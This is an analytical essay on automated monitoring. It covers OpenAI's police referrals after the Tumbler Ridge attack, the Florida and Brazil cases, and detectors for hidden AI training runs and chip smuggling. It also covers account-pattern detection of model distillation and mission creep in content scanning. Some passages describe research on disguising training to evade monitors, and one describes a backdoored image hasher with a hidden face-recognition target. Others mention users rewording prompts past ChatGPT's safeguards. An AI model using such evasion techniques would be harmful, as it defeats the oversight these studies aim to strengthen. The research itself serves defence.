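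In February 2026 the same person, by then 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including children at a school. Canadian police confirmed that OpenAI had contacted them after the attack, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*. Once the attacker's name was public, OpenAI discovered a second account, which its system for spotting returning banned users had missed.

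The monitor had therefore worked, and the miss came at the last step, when people judged what the flag meant. They lacked evidence from outside the conversation, much as Google's reviewers did. Sean Zadig, Yahoo's chief information security officer, told The New York Times that judging a threat requires researching where the user lives, what they have posted on other platforms and whether they have the means to act. Tim Marple, who used to work on OpenAI's investigations team, argued that the police should decide which threats are credible. The police can look up some information that a company can't, such as earlier calls to an address.

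OpenAI said it was cautious because police questioning is distressing for someone who turns out to have meant no harm. Marple suggested another reason, and both could be true. A referral also shows the police how the company's own product responded to someone planning violence, and he said OpenAI was reluctant to volunteer evidence that might reflect badly on it.

Nobody can know whether a referral in June would have prevented an attack eight months later. The police would have had to find grounds to act, and the effect of their action would have had to last until February.

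### Looser criteria for telling the police

O'Leary told the minister that OpenAI had since made its referral criteria more flexible, with advice from mental-health, behavioural and law-enforcement experts. A user no longer has to reveal a target, a means and a time before OpenAI makes a referral. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025.

In his letter of 26 February, O'Leary dates the work with these experts to "several months ago", so at least some of the loosening came before the attack. After the attack, OpenAI met with Canadian ministers and also promised to keep strengthening the criteria, set up a direct contact with the Canadian police, get better at detecting banned users who return, and periodically reassess the thresholds of its automated monitors.

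It is easy to write criteria that would have flagged one known attacker, but harder to find out how many other accounts they would have flagged. OpenAI could apply the new criteria to every account it banned for violent content in June 2025 and count the referrals, but it has not published such a test.

Suppose reviewers look at 10,000 accounts that a monitor has flagged for violence, and ten of the users will go on to attack somebody. Under strict criteria, the company refers 100 accounts to the police, including five of the ten. Under looser criteria, it refers 1,000, including eight. The looser criteria catch three more attackers, but the police also question 897 more people who were never going to hurt anyone, or 299 for each extra attacker. By the cost rule for thresholds, the change is worthwhile if a missed attack does more harm than 299 needless police inquiries. After a school shooting,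 many people would accept that without hesitation. But if a referral stops only one attacker in ten, the police make 2,990 needless inquiries for each attack prevented.

Critics warned about these extra inquiries soon after Tumbler Ridge. Marple thought chatbot conversations were easier to judge than web searches because they contain much more text, but he acknowledged that false positives include people writing fiction, people indulging a fantasy, and researchers who invent believable threats to test chatbots. Mike German, a former FBI agent who now campaigns for civil liberties, said that more reports might overwhelm the police, who can do little with late or vague ones. Such overload can develop quickly. For example, the Austrian unit received nearly 4,400 child-abuse reports per post in a year.

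Marple nevertheless wanted a law that would make chatbot companies report suspicious activity, as banks report suspicious payments. Zadig objected that such a law could turn companies into agents of the government. The companies' investigations might then count as unreasonable searches under the US Constitution, which could make it harder to use what they found. This is a strong practical objection even for someone who cares only about catching attackers.

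### More than 200 referrals in three months

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) lists what the announcement left out. OpenAI did not name the countries or agencies, separate threats against particular people from broader plots, or disclose how many referrals led to arrests or charges. It gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so outsiders can't tell how much the looser criteria increased the number. It also did not give the number of users or conversations it had monitored.

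If ChatGPT still had only 800 million weekly users, 200 referrals would be one for every four million of them. Such referrals are much rarer than child-safety reports, of which OpenAI sent more than 126,000 in the first half of the year, but more common than emergency requests from governments, of which it received 28 in the same six months. Although the periods differ, it seems that OpenAI usually starts the process itself when it shares a user's data in an emergency.

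OpenAI said the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". That could be true whether 150 of the 200 people referred were planning violence or only 20 were and the police had questioned the other 180 needlessly. The outcomes of all 200 cases, treated as a random sample, could be used to estimate the precision of the referrals (the share of people referred who were planning violence) to within about seven percentage points.

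OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. OpenAI has promised to include "relevant data" but, as Rijo notes, has not committed to publishing bans or referrals by country.

OpenAI is also adding milder responses. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats. Since July, parents who have linked their account to a teenager's get an alert if OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over violence. Ending a chat does little harm to a crime writer, so weaker evidence can justify it. It is harder to decide how much evidence an alert to a parent should require, because the harm it could do depends on the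 family.

### A guilty plea in Florida

OpenAI supported its claim about violent plots with links to news reports of two cases, although it had referred both before July. In one, a 25-year-old man in Florida began telling ChatGPT in March 2026 about a breakup with his girlfriend of six months. His messages soon turned to rape, murder and suicide, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a USA Today report. He wrote that he would kill her by the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and in May federal agents gave two months of his messages to the county sheriff's office. By then he was also threatening her family.

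An officer read the messages and judged that they went beyond vague venting to rehearsal and planning. The police then visited the woman, who was 21. She said she had been so afraid of his reaction that she ended the relationship by phone. He had since pursued her with calls and messages from different numbers, and she had kept screenshots of many of them.

Prosecutors charged him with aggravated stalking, written threats to kill and unlawful use of a phone, which together carried up to 25 years in prison. On 13 August he pleaded guilty to all three in return for eight years' probation, with no jail sentence and no felony conviction on his record. Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* adds that he must wear an electronic monitor for two years.

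A plea is weaker evidence than a verdict, since someone facing 25 years in prison has a strong reason to accept an offer without jail. Here, though, the screenshots supported the case independently of anything he typed into ChatGPT. The flag was correct by any reasonable definition, and it led the police to a woman in distress.

It is less clear that OpenAI prevented a murder. The man told ChatGPT he had bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun, but his lawyer said he owned no guns, according to the Korean news report *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026). If the lawyer was right, even a user who was guilty of stalking had made up part of his plan. Asia Business Daily also dates his threat to kill her "by the end of this month" to March, so that deadline had passed weeks before the local police received his messages. It is unclear from the published accounts when OpenAI alerted the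 FBI, and the delay may have been at the FBI.

### Fifty-four days in custody in Brazil

The other case remains unresolved. For almost two months, a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo exchanged messages with ChatGPT that police describe as plans to kill his eight-year-old son, attack other people and then take his own life. In one message, he said he had offered somebody 50,000 to kill him and the boy, but the person had refused because the victim was a child. Investigators say he also asked about poisons, including ricin, and reworded his questions to get past ChatGPT's safeguards, according to BBC News Mundo's *Peligrosa consulta hecha a Chatgpt provocó que la Policía lo detuviera* (2026).

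OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. The justice ministry passed the case to the state police. They arrested him three days later, on 19 June, because they believed he meant to kill his son before the 20th. They searched his property and found four bottles of unidentified substances and a rope tied in a knot. The head of the state's cybercrime unit said the search had corroborated everything OpenAI provided.

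This seems to overstate what the police found. A rope may support the fear of suicide, and the bottles could matter a great deal if they contain poison, but in mid-September investigators were still waiting for the laboratory results. They were also examining his phone to see whether he had ever contacted a hired killer.

The man denies intending to harm his son. His lawyer says he was talking nonsense to a chatbot and took no step towards a crime. Brazilian law normally treats a crime as committed only once someone begins to carry it out. He was released on 13 August, after 54 days in custody, because the investigation had taken too long. By mid-September he had not been charged, but he was still under investigation and had to wear an electronic monitor and stay away from his son and the boy's mother.

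It would be wrong to count this case as either a false accusation or a disrupted plot. The messages were alarming enough that few people would want a company to ignore them, especially with a child's life apparently at risk within days. Still, this man, whom nobody has charged, spent nearly two months in custody, while the man in Florida who admitted three felonies got no jail sentence. An early arrest may be safest for a possible victim, but it makes the suspect bear much of the burden of the uncertainty before anyone has resolved it.

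In both cases, the material that reached investigators apparently contained only what the man had typed. The Florida officer noted that ChatGPT's replies were missing, and the Brazilian lawyer complained of the same thing, according to Rijo. The replies could show whether the chatbot had set up a fictional scene, encouraged the user or tried to calm him down. Diniz (2026), in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso*, reports that Brazilian experts have questioned how far such messages can serve as evidence without the complete conversation. OpenAI has the replies, so it could easily remove this source of error.

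### Which errors become public

These cases show where errors arise and the harm they do, but not how common they are. Google disabled more than 270,000 accounts over child abuse material in 2021, according to Hill. The two known mistakes amount to fewer than one in 100,000 of those accounts, but if 1% of the decisions were wrong, Google falsely accused more than 2,700 people that year, and almost none of them have spoken publicly.

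People who are wrongly accused are likely to stay silent, because few want their name next to such an accusation even when they can disprove it. Reporters also need cases they can check. Mark and Cassio had doctors and police officers who could confirm their accounts. A parent who took a bath-time photo for no medical reason would find it harder to persuade anyone, although the picture might be just as innocent. OpenAI itself chose the two referrals it cited as evidence that it disrupts violent plots.

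A missed attack becomes known without such help. Ministers summoned OpenAI within weeks of the Tumbler Ridge killings, and the company sent its list of promises two days after the meeting. Google, by contrast, kept Mark's account closed even after the police had cleared him and a national newspaper had asked about it.

Companies respond to false positives when many customers can see them. Anthropic narrowed its biology safeguards about two months after users began complaining that Fable 5 wouldn't discuss ordinary biology. Those users knew immediately that a monitor had stopped them, had nothing to be ashamed of and could post a screenshot. Someone whom a company reports to the police may first hear about it from a police officer or, like Mark, from a letter ten months later.

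OpenAI has promised to reassess its thresholds periodically, which could in principle raise them as well as lower them. To raise them, the company would need to learn from the police which referrals came to nothing. It has not said whether it collects that information.

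## Evidence on monitoring computing power and access to models

The people in these cases came under suspicion because of something they had typed or photographed, which monitors of computing power don't see. A cloud company or a chip can record how many chips a customer uses and for how long, how much electricity the chips draw, how much data passes between them, where they are and who is paying. Most proposals to use such records target two offences: training a very large AI model without declaring it, and smuggling advanced chips into countries that may not import them. AI companies also check account records for a third, the mass copying of a model's answers to train a rival.

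### From billing records to training logs

From October 2023 to January 2025, an American executive order required developers to report any training run of more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a run of that size takes about 29,000 chips for 100 days. A cloud company could therefore rule out such a run by almost all its customers from their bills alone.

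A developer might split the work among several cloud companies so that no single bill looked suspicious. *Governing through the cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) proposes that these companies keep records on their customers, verify them and sometimes enforce the rules. Identity checks can connect accounts that belong to the same firm but can't show what the firm did with the chips, so other proposals add a classifier that separates training jobs from other jobs.

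Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests sampling the records of training instead. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and the developer would keep a log of the run. Inspectors would pick chips at random and check whether the log accounted for their snapshots. If an undeclared run used 1% of a company's chips, a random sample of 300 chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one from that run. A developer who had lost the log of a lawful run would also fail the check. Kimpson, Baker and Graham object in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) that logging on the chip means trusting hardware that the suspect controls.

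### Telling training from other work

Rahman and Tajdari tested how well a classifier can recognise training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use. They collected about 1,400 recordings on nine models of chip. Of these, 867 were of training runs, almost half of them disguised, and 352 were of inference (using a finished model to answer requests). The rest included scientific simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. The classifier classified 30-second segments with a sensitivity of 98.9% and a false positive rate of 3.06%.

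Training is recognisable partly because it needs about three times as much computation as inference for the same amount of text. The researchers tried 20 families of disguises, such as mixing training with inference. When the attacker could study an earlier version of the classifier, a version that had not been trained on the particular disguise detected only 43–87% of the training.

Someone who controls a chip's software could also forge its readings, so these results assume tamper-resistant hardware. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores signals that might still be informative when inspectors can trust neither the chip nor its host computer. Inspectors could also use their own sensor. The 97% accuracy in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* came from a probe clamped around one chip's power cables, which made 930 five-second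 recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Disguising the training reduced its speed by 28–69%. Such probes may reveal more about the content of the work than they seem to, since the same paper cites attacks that recovered a model's weights from physical signals.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a monitor that checks whether a chip is doing the work its operator declared. Inspectors record the chip's electrical current during the declared work, and the monitor flags anything that looks different, so it needs no examples of cheating. On one chip, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

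However, the chip was idle for most of those 8.8 hours. It answered requests for less than half an hour, and although the monitor raised no alarm in that time, the true rate during such work could be as high as six an hour. Even at one alarm per 8.8 hours, 100,000 chips with a probe each would produce more than 11,000 alarms an hour.

A single meter on a data centre's power supply would produce fewer false alarms. In large training runs, thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls with the same rhythm. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a detector that followed this rhythm as it drifted caught undisguised runs in at least 96% of five-minute windows, with a false positive rate of 1% per window. A day has 288 of these windows, so an honest data centre would set off the detector about three times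 a day.

The researchers therefore also combined the evidence from successive windows. Over 2,000 simulated days of honest work, the combined test raised three false alarms. It still caught 87% of runs that used the best disguise they found, and training an equally good model under that disguise took 93% more computation. The results are encouraging, but the researchers had no measurements from a real data centre and invented their own model of how inference uses power. If real inference is more rhythmic than they assumed, the false positive rate will be higher.

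*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines how much hidden computation of any kind a site's electricity use could allow. Kimpson reports that this limit becomes much tighter if inspectors can rerun the declared work themselves.

### Lawful work that looks like training

Kimpson and colleagues' detector responds to a regular cycle, which work other than training can also have. A scientific simulation may repeat the same calculation at every time step. Large-scale inference can also be regular, for example when a company tests a model on millions of questions or sets aside a group of servers to read prompts. The power controller on one kind of chip also produced a cycle close to the frequency range of training.

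Reading a prompt requires intense calculation, so it resembles training more than writing the answer does. Kimpson tested two published detectors on recordings of prompt reading. One, which its developers had trained to resist disguises, flagged every recording as training. The other flagged only 2.4% of them but completely missed one form of hidden training. Each had performed well on its developers' own recordings, so a laboratory accuracy of 97% is weak evidence of how well a detector will work in a data centre with a different mix of work.

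Training is also legal, so a perfect detector of training would flag every university that trains a model. The offence is conducting a large run without declaring it, so an inspector has to compare each flag with the size of the job and the list of declared runs. Kimpson's monitor comes closer to detecting the offence because its alarm signals undeclared work rather than training, but it also goes off when someone forgets to declare a simulation. In one test, its alarm was on for 99.8% of the time that the chip did undeclared non-AI work.

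An incomplete declaration can cause both false alarms and missed training. When the inspectors' recordings included only the writing of answers, the monitor raised alarms almost constantly while the chip was idle. When they used recordings of idle time only to set the threshold, the threshold rose so far that the monitor raised no alarms at all, missing all 188 episodes of hidden training. An operator who secretly trained a model during the recording could prevent detection in the same way. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors supervise the recording and regularly run some training themselves to check that the monitor detects it.

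### A thousand false alarms among 100,000 jobs

Suppose cloud companies run 100,000 large jobs in a year, ten of which are undeclared training runs. A monitor with a false positive rate of 1% per job flags about 1,000 lawful jobs. Even if it catches all ten undeclared runs, only about 1% of its flags are correct. If Rahman and Tajdari's rate of 3.06% applied to whole jobs, the monitor would raise about 3,060 false alarms, and only one flag in 307 would be correct.

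Inspectors could probably cope with this precision, though it would be disastrous if every flag led to a police visit. Resolving 1,000 alarms at two working days each would occupy about nine people for a year. In the earlier example of a billion chat users, the monitor flagged a million innocent people, a thousand times as many.

The customers are also few, and their identities are known. A company that rents thousands of chips has a contract, a billing address and engineers who can explain what a job was for. Inspectors can ask for its records or run part of the job again, which gives them evidence that the first monitor did not have. If 99% of the flagged lawful jobs pass this second check, ten remain under suspicion alongside the ten real offenders, and precision rises from 1% to 50%. A father whose photos Google had flagged could not offer its reviewers comparable evidence until the police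 became involved.

Clustered errors are less harmful here too, because if a monitor repeatedly mistakes one weather centre's simulations for training, inspectors can investigate once and add that type of work to the declaration. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which inspectors investigate before deciding whether anyone has broken an agreement.

Investigations still burden the companies being investigated. A company may have to reveal trade secrets to prove its innocence, and a small laboratory may not have staff to answer questions. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to choose a low threshold because it fears missing a run, and a cloud company to choose a higher one because it doesn't want to accuse its customers. The regulator's choice is easier to defend if a flag leads only to a request for records than if it automatically stops the job.

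### Checking where a chip is

Customs officers can't follow every chip through a chain of dealers, so several proposals would make chips report their location. *Location verification for AI chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2025) describes a method in which a server in a known place sends a message to the chip and measures how long the reply takes. The chip can sign the reply with a secret key to prove which chip sent it. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away.

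A quick reply is good evidence that a chip is nearby, because a distant chip can't speed up the signal, though this assumes nobody has stolen the chip's key. A slow reply proves much less, since a busy network can make a nearby chip appear far away. The method's accidental errors therefore fall mainly on honest owners. Smugglers might disconnect their chips from the internet, so inspectors would also have to investigate chips that don't reply, including those that are broken, in storage or offline for security.

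The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require a way to detect diverted chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, statements by companies and location signals as the options. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) reports that a House committee passed a version in March 2026 and that Congress was still negotiating in mid-November whether to include it in the annual defence bill. Rehman objects that the bill calls only for "periodic" inspections, which owners could prepare for by moving smuggled chips elsewhere.

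The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia already offers Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could show which country the chips are in.

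Supporters also point to prototypes. Dorsey (2026) notes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have demonstrated location checks on Nvidia's H100 chips using signal delay. Trade associations want validation "at a global deployment scale" first, which the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, calls a Catch-22. A smaller trial could settle part of the dispute. By the rule of three, checking 30,000 honest chips without a false alarm would show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate was below one in 10,000. At a rate of one in 10,000, checking a million honest chips once would still produce about 100 false alarms, which investigators could follow up.

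It is still uncertain how rare chip smuggling is, and therefore how precise such checks would be. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed smuggling was happening (Caro, 2026, *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*).

Foster plans a stricter bill that would require a licence to operate advanced chips and verify that licence before a chip could connect. A false positive could then shut down a lawful data centre without any investigation. By contrast, the draft Chip Security Act prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

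### Finding mass copying in account patterns

Copying a model's answers takes many requests but not many chips. The 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported in February 2026 averaged roughly 670 exchanges each. A busy business customer could easily exceed that, so volume per account would not have revealed the copying.

Anthropic looked for coordination between accounts. *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* reports that Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The accounts operated in clusters through commercial proxy services, which hide the origin of requests. Their requests concentrated on Claude's strongest skills, such as programming and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic responded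 with classifiers, behavioural "fingerprints", stricter account verification and data sharing with other laboratories.

Together these signs are much stronger evidence than any one account's requests, but lawful customers can show some of them too. A company that tests AI models sends thousands of systematic questions and switches to a new model on the day it appears, and a reseller may pass many customers' requests through the same few addresses. If a monitor wrongly flags a reseller's customers as one conspiracy, all of them could lose access.

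Anthropic did not publish how many innocent accounts it had flagged. The three companies had not responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation, so outsiders had heard only one side. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' answers. This makes the general accusation more plausible but does not show that Anthropic identified every account correctly.

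The number of accounts that Anthropic closed wouldn't measure the monitor's precision either. Anthropic prohibits all use of its services from China (The Hacker News, 2026), so it could correctly close an account there for breaking that rule even if the user had never copied anything.

Mass copying also has an unusual base rate, because one offender may need thousands of accounts. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, 24,000 of them fraudulent, and a monitor catches them all with a false positive rate of 0.1%. It also flags about 10,000 innocent accounts, so about 71% of its flags are correct. If the company closes the fraudulent accounts and only 240 new ones appear, only about 2% of the monitor's flags will be correct. A monitor that performed well during a large campaign can therefore flag mostly innocent accounts after the campaign ends, even if the software hasn't changed.

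### The order to exclude foreign nationals

The export controls that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone in June 2026 required it to identify a much larger group of users. The order arrived on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States.

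CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the order did not require a general shutdown. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Willison's program, which sent Fable "hi" about once a minute, received its last answer shortly before 10 p.m. Eastern time, about four and a half hours after the order arrived.

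Anthropic in effect used a monitor that flagged every user. Such a monitor has a sensitivity and a false positive rate of 100%, and its precision equals the base rate. If a "violation" meant use by a foreign national, precision may have been quite high, since Anthropic has customers around the world, and the false positives were the Americans. But the government was concerned about a technique for getting past Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. If a violation meant using that technique, almost every suspension was a false positive. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people.

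An internet address shows roughly where a user is, not their nationality, so a monitor that relied on it would have admitted a French student in Boston and blocked an American in Paris. Checking passports would have been more accurate, but Anthropic could not have done that for all its users in an evening. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed internal controls based on users' nationality.

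Access returned first to customers whom the government could consider individually. On 26 June the government approved restoring Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, as Anthropic later reported. Everyone else had to wait until the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

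## The documentary record on monitoring put to new purposes

In June 2026 the US government suddenly required Anthropic to exclude foreigners, although the company had not built its account checks to sort people by nationality. Critics of automated monitoring have long warned of mission creep, in which a system accepted for one purpose ends up serving others. Some of the uses they predicted have happened, while others remain proposals or fears.

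### Why only policy limits what a scanner looks for

A program that matches hashes does the same calculation whether a listed hash came from an abuse image or from a photograph of the Tiananmen protests. Whoever controls the list can therefore give the system a new target without changing the software.

In August 2021, Apple announced a plan to scan users' photos for known child sexual abuse images. Two months later, Abelson and colleagues published the first version of a paper concluding that "only policy decisions" stop such a scanner from searching for other material that interests governments. Extending it from still pictures to text or voice would take a software update. The public can't check the list of target images, because showing people the pictures would be a crime.

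Besides arguing what a scanner could do, Abelson and colleagues predict what will happen: "Once capabilities are built, reasons will be found to make use of them." They thought that courts might order searches for intimate pictures shared without consent, and that copyright owners might sue next. This prediction needs separate evidence, because governments don't use every power they have. According to the paper, the EU, Britain and Australia already have laws under which they could make companies redirect existing scanners.

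A classifier is harder to redirect than a list because its developer has to retrain it. Anthropic's method of generating training examples from written rules has made this much easier, because a developer can start adding a topic by writing a few new paragraphs of rules.

### Political keywords and terrorist videos

In 2009 China ordered computer makers to install a program called Green Dam on every PC sold in the country. The government presented it as a pornography filter. Abelson and colleagues report that it also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", a banned religious movement, and reported them to the authorities. Green Dam is the clearest proven case of a scanner on people's own devices serving a political purpose. It is weaker evidence of gradual expansion, because the government may have planned the political surveillance from the start.

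Hash matching for terrorist content was closer to mission creep in the ordinary sense. In December 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of hashes of terrorist images and videos, years after they had begun using hashes to detect child abuse images. They did this openly, and a match did not lead to automatic removal because each company applied its own rules.

The new purpose made errors harder to judge. An abuse image is illegal for almost anyone to possess, but a video of a killing may be propaganda when one account posts it and evidence of a war crime when another does. Abelson and colleagues point out that services that simply delete such footage deprive journalists and human-rights lawyers of evidence.

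These lists applied to material that people put on the companies' services. The EU has also discussed client-side scanning for terrorism and organised crime, according to the same paper, but no EU law requires phones to search for either.

### Apple's second thoughts

Apple first answered its critics in 2021 by pointing to its human reviewers and its rule that two organisations must supply every hash. It also promised to publish a root hash for each version of the hash list, a short code that changes if anyone adds, removes or alters an entry. Users could compare this code with the one on their phone, and an outside auditor could confirm that the list held only hashes that both organisations had supplied.

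These measures would have made it difficult to change the list secretly or to give one person's phone a different list. They offered less protection against an open change. A government could pass a law requiring Apple to search for something else, and Apple could drop the two-organisation rule in its next software update.

Apple postponed the plan within weeks and cancelled it in December 2022. Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, explained the decision in an August 2023 letter to the Heat Initiative, a child-safety campaign. Wired published the letter, in which he wrote that scanning for one type of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance" and could create a desire to search other encrypted messaging systems. He also warned that scanning would give data thieves new weaknesses to exploit.

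Apple had thus adopted much of the argument it had tried to answer two years earlier. Its change of mind deserves some weight, because few knew the proposed safeguards better. But Apple had also been heavily criticized for the plan, and its letter is still a prediction. The system never ran, so nobody can know whether governments would have tried to extend it.

### The EU's temporary permission

Until December 2020, email and messaging companies could scan messages under the EU's general data-protection law. A telecoms reform then brought them under stricter rules on confidential communications, which put the scanning in legal doubt. The temporary law of 2021 let them continue scanning, but only for child abuse images and grooming. It was meant to last until August 2024, and lawmakers later extended it to April 2026.

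The Commission proposed a second extension on 19 December 2025, less than four months before the deadline. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, suspects that the Commission waited on purpose to pressure the negotiators (*Did the EU Parliament really vote not to protect children online?*, 2026). Parliament was willing to extend the law to August 2027 with a narrower scope, but could not agree with the governments. On 26 March it rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions (European Parliament, *Child sexual abuse online*, 2026).

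The law lapsed on 3 April, and the governments began trying to revive it. In a June note, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Council of the EU acknowledged that it would be "without precedent" for the governments to adopt a position after Parliament had rejected the proposal. The rules favoured the governments at the second reading, because Parliament could reject their text only with an absolute majority, 361 of its 720 members. The 311 votes that were enough in March would have fallen short. Dreyer (2026) warned in *EU Extends Voluntary Chat Control* that the fast-track procedure could bypass committee hearings and an assessment of the effect on fundamental rights.

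Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reported that opponents failed to stop the revived law on 9 July, and that it runs until April 2028. Parliament did win one change, which excludes messages to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". Its text, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a REGULATION OF THE EUROPEAN PARLIAMENT AND OF THE COUNCIL* (2026), still permits scanning only to combat child abuse, and lets companies store data about a suspected case for no more than 12 months.

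A law that was supposed to last three years will therefore have run for nearly seven, apart from the gap in 2026, but lawmakers have not added terrorism or any other offence to it. Dreyer objects that the law lets private companies do something that EU courts would probably not let a state do, so it may already go too far even without a new purpose.

### What became of compulsory scanning

In May 2022 the Commission proposed a permanent law that went much further. Companies that received an order would have had to search for known images, new images and grooming, including in encrypted messages. Parliament answered in 2023 that a judicial authority should approve each order, for a limited time and as a last resort. As of November 2025, critics had defeated the expansion they feared most. That month the governments dropped the explicit obligation to scan all private messages, according to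 a report quoted by Tsai (2025) in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*.

Other parts of the permanent law have expanded. The June note records a provisional agreement to cover manuals that explain how to find and abuse children. It also describes a compromise that would let companies search stored files as well as messages. Both additions are still about protecting children. The negotiators also modelled part of the procedure for removing abuse images on an EU law against terrorist content, whereas critics usually fear that child-protection measures will be extended to other purposes.

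Voluntary scanning is still in dispute. At least nine governments want companies to be free to look for known images, new images and grooming, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), which summarises a leaked German diplomatic cable of 18 November. Parliament wants to limit searches to known images and specific users, with prior approval. Rudl (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* that talks at the end of September ended without agreement on this point.

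The question of encryption had seemed nearly settled, because the negotiators had provisionally left encrypted content out. But Reuter (2026) reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that a document leaked on 1 December contains an Irish proposal to drop the explicit protection of encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association believes that this could allow client-side scanning. According to Breyer (2026), in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*, nearly 600 scientists urged the EU to give up untargeted scanning altogether. There was still no deal when ambassadors discussed the law on 2 December, and the negotiators were due to meet again on the 8th. If they fail to agree, the temporary law continues until April 2028.

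### Face recognition hidden in an image matcher

Most of this debate assumes that an expansion would be visible in the law or on the list. In *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose* (2023), Jain, Creţu and colleagues tested whether someone could hide one in the hashing software. They imagined an attacker, such as a government agency, that supplies the software, can add a picture to the list and sees the pictures the system flags.

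The researchers trained ten image matchers to find copies of known pictures and also to give similar hashes to all photographs of one chosen person, a different person for each matcher. The researchers also trained ten ordinary matchers for comparison.

| Median result | Ordinary matcher | Matcher with a hidden target |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of known pictures found | 49.5% | 49.3% |
| New photos of the target found | 1.2% | 67.2% |
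| New photos of someone other than the target matched to known photos of that same person | 1.1% | 0.5% |

The hidden function barely impaired the official one. An inspector who tested the software for general face recognition would find none, because the hidden function recognised only the target.

To switch the function on, the attacker needs a listed hash that resembles the target's photographs. The researchers showed that one such hash is often enough. They used the method of Struppek and colleagues to alter an image until it had the required hash, using dog photographs in place of illegal pictures. The altered pictures looked nearly the same as the originals, with a median similarity of 0.98 out of 1. In a real attack, a child-safety organisation that checked such an entry would see a genuine abuse image.

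The matchers also mistook other people for the target about 83 times per million photographs. If one photograph in a million showed the target, fewer than 1% of the matchers' flags would be correct. An attacker who could look at the flagged photographs might tolerate these errors, but a government agency would see strangers' private photographs.

Jain and colleagues argue that the extra flags would not arouse suspicion. In a test on 1.4 million varied pictures, the matchers wrongly flagged about 2,774 per million whether or not the target's hashes were on the list. That rate is about 90,000 times the one Apple measured for NeuralHash, and a more accurate scanner would produce far fewer false flags to conceal the attacker's. Under Apple's plan, the attacker would also have needed 30 matches on one account, which a phone with about 45 photographs of the target would reach on average. The matches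 would then have had to get past the second hash and the reviewers.

The experiment proves that a hidden purpose is technically possible. It is not evidence that anybody has built one into a working scanner.

### Proving what is on the list

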